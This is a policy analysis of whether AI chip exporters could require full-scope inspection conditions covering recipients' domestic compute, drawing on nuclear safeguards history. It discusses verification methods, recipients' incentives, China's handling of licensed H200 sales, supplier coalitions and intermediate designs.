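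To detect secret projects, inspectors would depend more on people reporting them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person on a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, a project of 287 people would have a 76% chance of exposure, and a project of 50 people would have a 22% chance. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which overstates the chance of exposure because a government would pick loyal staff and watch them. If AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would know about the project. Rewards could make reporting more likely. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion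 since 2010.

Intelligence agencies would probably find more violations than inspectors would. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to look for secret nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations this way. But a tip is useful to inspectors only if they can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but according to Scher no member has ever demanded one.

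The number of inspections needed is partly a political question. In the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. According to War on the Rocks, governments rather than seismologists chose these numbers, based on how much uncertainty they could accept. The treaty they signed did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

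### Limits on what any inspector could verify

All of this concerns large training runs, and a condition covering AI research in general would be much harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a developer would eventually need a larger cluster to test them, but that cluster might still be too small for satellites to find.

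A full-scope condition therefore has to exempt small-scale work, and whether inspectors can check it depends on the threshold the exporter chooses. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to thousands of chips working for several months, and suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands may be more practical. With that higher limit, hidden sites would be difficult to build, but a country could legally do runs of well over 10²⁶ operations without telling anyone. A limit of a few thousand chips would cover those runs, but inspectors would be unlikely to find the sites that broke the condition.

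### Confidentiality

Operators have good reasons not to let foreign inspectors see what their chips are doing. The records that would prove compliance include model weights, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable property. A government's own data centres may also hold military or intelligence work. Lists of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues think this risk is manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

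One way to protect the host's secrets is to do the analysis in a facility that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, and the host controls everything that leaves the building. The host loads its weights and code, the computers run agreed tests, and the inspectors take away only the result. A result of "compliant" or "not compliant" carries one bit of information, while a model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains eight trillion bits. The protection is weaker if inspectors need more detail to settle a doubtful case. A few kilobytes cannot hold a model, but Baker and colleagues warn that they could hold an algorithm or some of the training data.

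Sealed devices would let the operator keep the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recorders on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each recorder stores only a hash, a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later request the data behind a particular hash and have a privacy-preserving facility check them. The operator cannot substitute a harmless file because its hash would not match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a similar system that engineers could add to existing data centres, based on random checks of records the operator has already committed to.

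Both sides would have to trust the equipment. The host might suspect a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors might suspect tampering. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security features from Intel and AMD, two of the most experienced chip companies. Ansari argues that the devices need only show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, which is more achievable than making tampering impossible.

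Reporting thresholds also help. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that only the largest data centres should send usage reports, and that these should be anonymous. In one version, an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the run itself.

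These replies mostly answer the commercial objection in theory, but nobody has yet built such a system at full scale. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which would give both sides something to test. The military objection is harder to answer. A hash recorder protects the contents of a declared data centre, but checking that the declaration is complete depends on visits to undeclared buildings, and the host may want to keep a building's purpose secret even if there are no AI chips inside.

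### Recipients with and without a chip industry

The burden of a full-scope condition varies widely between countries. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. If a country imports all its chips, someone abroad can therefore confirm nearly every entry in its chip inventory.

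| What inspectors need to know | Country that imports all its chips | Country that also makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | Exporters' sales records and a search for smuggled chips | The same, plus years of factory records |
| New chips | Sales and customs records | The same, plus monitoring of chip, memory and packaging plants |
| Hidden sites | Limited to smuggled chips or purchases from another supplier | Could hold any home-made chips missing from the records |
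| Use of the chips | Meters, records and spot checks at large sites | The same, at more sites, including state laboratories |

For the Emirates, a full-scope condition would add little to what an exporter should already be checking, and the hours ledger would be the main extra work. Inspectors would count the American chips and ask whether anyone had bought from Huawei. A purchase large enough to matter would probably be detectable from Huawei's limited output as well as in the Emirates.

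In China, inspectors would begin with an opening inventory of the chips already in the country, equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. Some of these chips were bought illegally, and their owners would be reluctant to declare them. Nuclear inspections in South Africa show how difficult an opening inventory can be. When the country joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA had to reconstruct many years of uranium enrichment from the plant's operating records to judge whether South Africa had declared everything. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. It then opened its records and former weapons sites to inspectors, which allowed the IAEA to reach a conclusion that bookkeeping alone would not have supported.

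Few cost estimates have been published, and they cover equipment more than inspectors. The most precise meters would go on individual chips, so the imaginary country would need more than a million. Using one meter for every rack of 32 H100s would cut the number to about 40,000 but make measurements less accurate. Replacing chips whose security features prove inadequate would cost far more. Baker and colleagues give the example of four million H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. Chips that count their own operations would avoid much of the metering, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into use in sufficient numbers.

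A stock of 40,000 undeclared chips would remain a problem even if inspectors controlled all new production. The chips would make up a smaller share of the country's compute each year, but better algorithms would let them train increasingly capable models.

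## Whether recipients would accept full-scope conditions

Inspectors can look for undeclared chips only in a country that has agreed to let them. A recipient will agree if it prefers continued supply, with the rest of its AI work open to inspection, to its best alternative without the deal.

### The acceptance condition

Let V be the value of a country's AI work if it keeps buying the exporter's chips, A its value if the country turns to its best alternative, and C what the country loses by accepting the full-scope condition. The country accepts if V − A is greater than C. The alternative may combine domestic chips, a rival supplier and smuggling. A also reflects the chance that the exporter gives in, as the nuclear suppliers did with India after 16 years. The losses in C include whatever foreign inspectors learn, the price of meters and staff, and any work the condition stops.

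The exporter's leverage is V − A. To see how it varies, suppose that each doubling of a country's compute is worth the same to that country. This roughly reflects that extra chips matter less to a country that already has many. In the first three rows, the exporter offers 600,000 H100-equivalents. In the last row, it offers the 890,000 H200s that CNAS estimates the January rule would let China buy.

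| Recipient | Chips if it refuses | Chips if it accepts | Doublings at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no chips, has 20,000 installed | 20,000 | 620,000 | 5.0 |
| The same, but a rival would sell it 100,000 | 120,000 | 620,000 | 2.4 |
| The imaginary country, with 400,000 home-made chips | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 |
| China, with 1.8 million chips outside any new condition | 1,800,000 | 2,690,000 | 0.6 |

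The exporter has the least leverage over countries with the most domestic compute. A full-scope condition would add the most in those countries, because displacement defeats a chip-only condition there. C also rises with domestic compute, because there are more sites to open and more of them belong to the state or the armed forces.

A condition's requirements matter as much as its scope. If the imaginary country wants 300,000 chips' worth of large training runs, a full-scope ban would prevent all of them, while refusing the deal would leave it free to do them on its own chips. If it only had to give notice of each run, it would lose only some secrecy. An exporter that wants wide scope may therefore have to accept weaker requirements.

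Washington can also offer more. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. If Washington licensed those rentals as well as the H200s, but only in return for full-scope terms, China would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents if it accepted, slightly more than double the 1.8 million it would have if it refused.

The nuclear record suggests that C can matter more than supply. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil are the clearest cases of outside states that accepted full-scope safeguards after suppliers began to demand them. All three signed agreements in 1991, and each had its own enrichment technology. When the United States cut off fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, South Africa made its own. Supply played some part, since Germany, Brazil's main reactor supplier, had announced in 1990 that new contracts would require full scope.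 But all three states had much less left to hide by then. Argentina and Brazil had replaced military governments with civilian ones in the 1980s and no longer feared each other, and South Africa dismantled its weapons as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. India, Pakistan and Israel, whose fears had not eased, refused throughout.

### States with no chip industry

A country that imports all its chips would probably accept full-scope conditions, because it has a lot to lose by refusing and little to open beyond what item-specific conditions would already cover. The Emirates have already accepted more demanding terms. The Emirati company G42 gave up Huawei hardware, and Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the country promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

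It is less certain whether the exporter would insist on full-scope conditions, and a supply condition works only if the exporter is prepared to lose the sale. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return when it relaxed controls on the Emirates. The withdrawal of BIS's draft global rule is also discouraging. According to Fudan University, Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% and AMD's 2% on the day the press reported the draft, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the administration's wish to encourage exports. Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited American companies to assemble complete packages of chips, data storage, models and applications to sell abroad.

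Opposition at home can also make it politically harder for a willing government to sign. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell 2026) describes demonstrations in the Philippines against an American-backed technology hub. The protesters objected to the hub rather than to inspections, but a government facing such crowds will also find it harder to admit foreign inspectors.

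### States that can buy from Huawei

Malaysia, which was considering Huawei chips for its national AI project, has a partial alternative to US chips, depending on how many Huawei could spare. If Huawei exported a tenth of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, it would sell 88,000 abroad. That is seven times the size of Malaysia's project but only two-thirds of what the United States approved for G42 alone in November 2025. At that level, Huawei could make it easy for a few small buyers to refuse full-scope conditions, but not for a country that wants to build on the scale of the Gulf states.

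China is unlikely to export AI chips in large numbers while its own companies are short of them, but Beijing might still supply one or two countries for political reasons, as it did when it sold reactors to Pakistan. A buyer would have to accept the legal risk that BIS attaches to Ascend chips, and could lose access to Nvidia's.

China can weaken American leverage without exporting many chips. O'Keefe warns that safety conditions may have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer rules. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from a Washington think tank that opposed the H200 sales, describes a growing Chinese advantage in open-source models. A country that only wants to use AI can download such a model and run it on far fewer chips than it would need to train its own. The countries most likely to choose Chinese models for this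 purpose are also the least likely to do the training that worries the exporter.

### China's response to the H200 offer

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to FDD, the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. Chinese authorities were reportedly already planning limits on purchases and excluding the chips from domestic subsidies.

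The United States approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld its own permission. In September, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not moving. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries, but that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

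Chinese companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne's source said sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. A buyer that can get weaker chips without conditions has less reason to accept full-scope conditions on stronger ones, so an exporter that wanted buyers to accept them would have to restrict both kinds of chip.

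On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

These events are the best available evidence of how China would respond to a full-scope offer, and they suggest it would refuse. Beijing reportedly imposed its limits because of concern about dependence on American technology, not because of the conditions attached to the chips. Its officials apparently see little value in more H200s, even before considering the burden of inspections. A company may value the chips highly, but only the state can open its own laboratories to inspectors, so acceptance depends on how much the state values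 the chips.

Beijing may instead be holding out for better chips, and might give up more for Nvidia's latest than for the H200, which is at least two generations older. In July, the technology publication *The Information* reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but wanted the finished models to run on Chinese processors. Beijing therefore does want some American chips for training, but a ban on large training runs would take away most of what it hoped to gain from buying them.

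The United States also has less left to threaten China with, because it already withholds its best chips and much of the equipment for making them. To get China to accept full-scope conditions, it would have to offer looser controls in exchange for inspections, and American critics of the H200 sales would oppose loosening the controls.

### The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 before December. Stan reports that the AI talks in May produced no signed agreement. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS's rule on remote access took effect.

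Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Trump and Xi met that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI. Neither account, as the press reported it, included chip terms.

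China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump seemed to separate limits on the most advanced chips from continued sales of weaker ones. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest American curbs, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. China could respond to a full-scope demand by placing conditions on its mineral exports. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that summit diplomacy was unlikely to bring substantive change in relations.

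No sale depends on the promise on military decisions, so it is not a supply condition. But it binds both sides equally, and Beijing accepted it within months of refusing to let in chips that came with one-sided terms. A vague promise is easy to make, so Beijing's acceptance is weak evidence that China would accept inspections if the United States accepted them too.

### Agreement among suppliers

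The nuclear condition needed the consent of France and West Germany, because a refused customer would have bought their reactors instead. The United States needs almost nobody's consent to set conditions on finished AI chips, because its own companies design most of them and the foreign direct product rule covers those that TSMC makes for other companies. The main supplier outside its control is Huawei.

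Other governments matter more when the recipient makes its own chips. O'Keefe notes that the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, is in the Netherlands, and that Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other key inputs. By his count, the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the supply chain's value. If these allies sold machines or memory to a country that had refused full-scope terms, its domestic compute would grow and American leverage would shrink. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to keep a coalition's most powerful members from acting alone, which might persuade other countries to join.

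The closest existing group is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. He reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best vehicle available. At the start of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that they need reliable supply chains.

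In June 2026, 35 countries signed a further statement on AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the group's members. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the June statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A full-scope condition would require members to regulate large training runs, which would fit badly with that commitment.

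Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), it sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection. It also proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Neither article mentions a commitment by signatories to refuse sales, accept inspections or limit training on their own territory.

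The declaration also has the wrong signatories for a suppliers' group. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands and Taiwan are missing, while several signatories are mainly buyers of chips. India and Israel have never accepted full-scope safeguards on their nuclear programmes. Signing did not earn Singapore much trust either, since four days later it was covered by BIS's new licence requirement for five high-risk countries.

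The working groups could still become useful. The suppliers who met under Zangger in 1971 took three years to publish a first list of goods and conditions, and more than 20 years passed before the main exporters agreed on full-scope conditions. Exporters of AI chips may not have that much time.

### Sovereignty and fairness

Governments and commentators already object to American conditions on American chips. Fudan University's analysis of the draft global rule argues that end-use checks, in which BIS officials visit a buyer to see where the chips are and who uses them, would undermine the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. It says data centres in Europe or Southeast Asia would become something like American "enclaves". It gives the example of Nscale, which planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 Nvidia GB300s. A cloud company in that position would have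 to choose between disclosing its customers, which would lose their trust, and refusing, which would lose it the chips.

A full-scope condition would go further and extend inspections to buildings that contain no American equipment. Defenders can answer that any buyer is free to decline, but that answer is weak when one country controls most of the supply. They can also point to the many states that let the IAEA inspect plants they built themselves, but those states admit international officials under an agreement they negotiated. BIS, by contrast, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. An international inspectorate would remove that conflict of interest, though it would not settle what the inspectors may see. O'Keefe proposes that each state's own regulators apply common standards, with checks by international experts and other members.

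Suppliers also tend to exempt themselves. The Warsaw statement let the five recognised nuclear-weapon states buy without full-scope safeguards, and an American condition on chip exports would limit training runs in Indonesia but not in the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised its other members help with civilian technology and negotiations on disarmament. West Germany, Japan and others still feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. The IAEA has inspected only a few of them, but the offer addressed the objection in principle.

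Under O'Keefe's plan for reciprocal conditions on AI, suppliers would meet the standards they ask of others and share the benefits, for instance through subsidised access to models, reserved capacity for running them, or cash. He concedes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes fell short of their aims. He also warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the benefits. Access to a model hosted abroad carries less of this risk than a gift of chips, because the supplier can switch it off, but the recipient may value it less for the same reason.

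The burden of reciprocity on the exporter depends on what the conditions require. American companies could accept a duty to report large training runs or test the resulting models. They would resist a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a government that won't impose such a ban at home has a weak case for imposing it abroad. Reciprocity also has to include inspection, because a recipient has no more reason to trust American declarations than the United States has to trust the recipient's.

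Many recipients suspect that safety is a cover for commercial advantage, and American policy gives them grounds. The draft global rule tied the largest purchases to investment in the United States, and the H200 sales came with a payment to the US Treasury. Fudan University complains that America "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and says that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the argument.

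A chip-only limit on training makes American chips less attractive than chips made in the recipient's own country, while the Ascend guidance makes Huawei's chips less attractive by threatening anyone who uses them. A full-scope condition applies equally to training runs on either, so it gives neither manufacturer an advantage. The commercial danger is that inspections could reveal a developer's methods to a government whose own companies compete with it. To make its safety argument more credible to recipients, an exporter could start by dropping the investment and revenue terms, which do nothing to make a training run safer.

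### Designs between chip-only and full scope

An exporter could ask for less than full scope and still cover some domestic compute. The four designs below reduce C in different ways.

#### A compute threshold

The condition could apply only in countries with enough compute for the training runs that concern the exporter. The draft global rule had tiers that counted only the chips in an order, and Fudan University puts the highest tier at 200,000 GB300s or the equivalent, about 760,000 H100s. A better threshold would count a country's total compute from every source. Most countries would then face no inspections, which would remove much of the sovereignty objection. The condition would be no more acceptable to the few countries above the threshold, of which China is the most important.

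#### New contracts only

The nuclear suppliers exempted existing agreements in 1992, and Russia was still relying on a 1988 agreement when it built reactors in India. A similar exemption for chips would do less damage, because chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, while a reactor can run for 60. If the imaginary country retired a fifth of its imported chips each year, 360,000 of the 600,000 would remain after two years and none after five. The exemption should specify the number of chips and a delivery date, since a broad framework agreement could cover purchases indefinitely. Buyers would hurry to place orders before the rule began. Exempting old contracts makes it easier for recipients to sign, but it doesn't change V − A for any country that needs a steady supply.

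#### The largest buyers only

Company-wide terms for the biggest importers would cover their domestic chips without involving the state. Terms for the ten Chinese companies with H200 approval, for example, would have covered Alibaba's own T-Head chips. The companies might well have agreed, given what they were willing to pay for smuggled or resold servers. But Beijing decides what they may import, and it could forbid them to sign. It could also move large training runs to laboratories outside the agreement. Company-wide terms are more promising in a country whose government does not direct its companies' compute, because moving a training run would require one company to hand its most valuable project to another.

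#### Terms that widen as domestic compute grows

Under the last design, the exporter sells on chip-only terms while the recipient has little other compute, and wider terms begin under the contract once it has more. The trigger should be an absolute amount, because if it were a share of the country's total, the recipient could stay below it by importing more, and its domestically made chips would be as useful as before. A natural trigger is 37,000 H100-equivalents from other sources, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Malaysia's proposed project would buy about 12,500, and if it bought that many every year, it would pass the trigger in the third year.

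This design has the advantage that the recipient agrees to the wider terms when it depends most on the exporter and has nothing to open to inspection, so it gives up little by agreeing. The contract could follow the principle that the IAEA adopted in 1973 and keep the obligation in force for as long as the recipient uses the chips, so that the recipient could not escape it by buying no more.

The recipient might break the promise when it reaches the trigger, since by then it would need the exporter less. The exporter could stop new sales and software support, but chips already delivered would keep working. A country planning its own chip industry would also see the trigger as a penalty for building one, which revives the complaint about commercial motives. The exporter also has to know how many other chips the country has, which is fairly easy if they come from Huawei in a few large orders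 but hard if the country makes them itself. The design therefore suits Malaysia or the Emirates much better than China, which passed any plausible trigger years ago.
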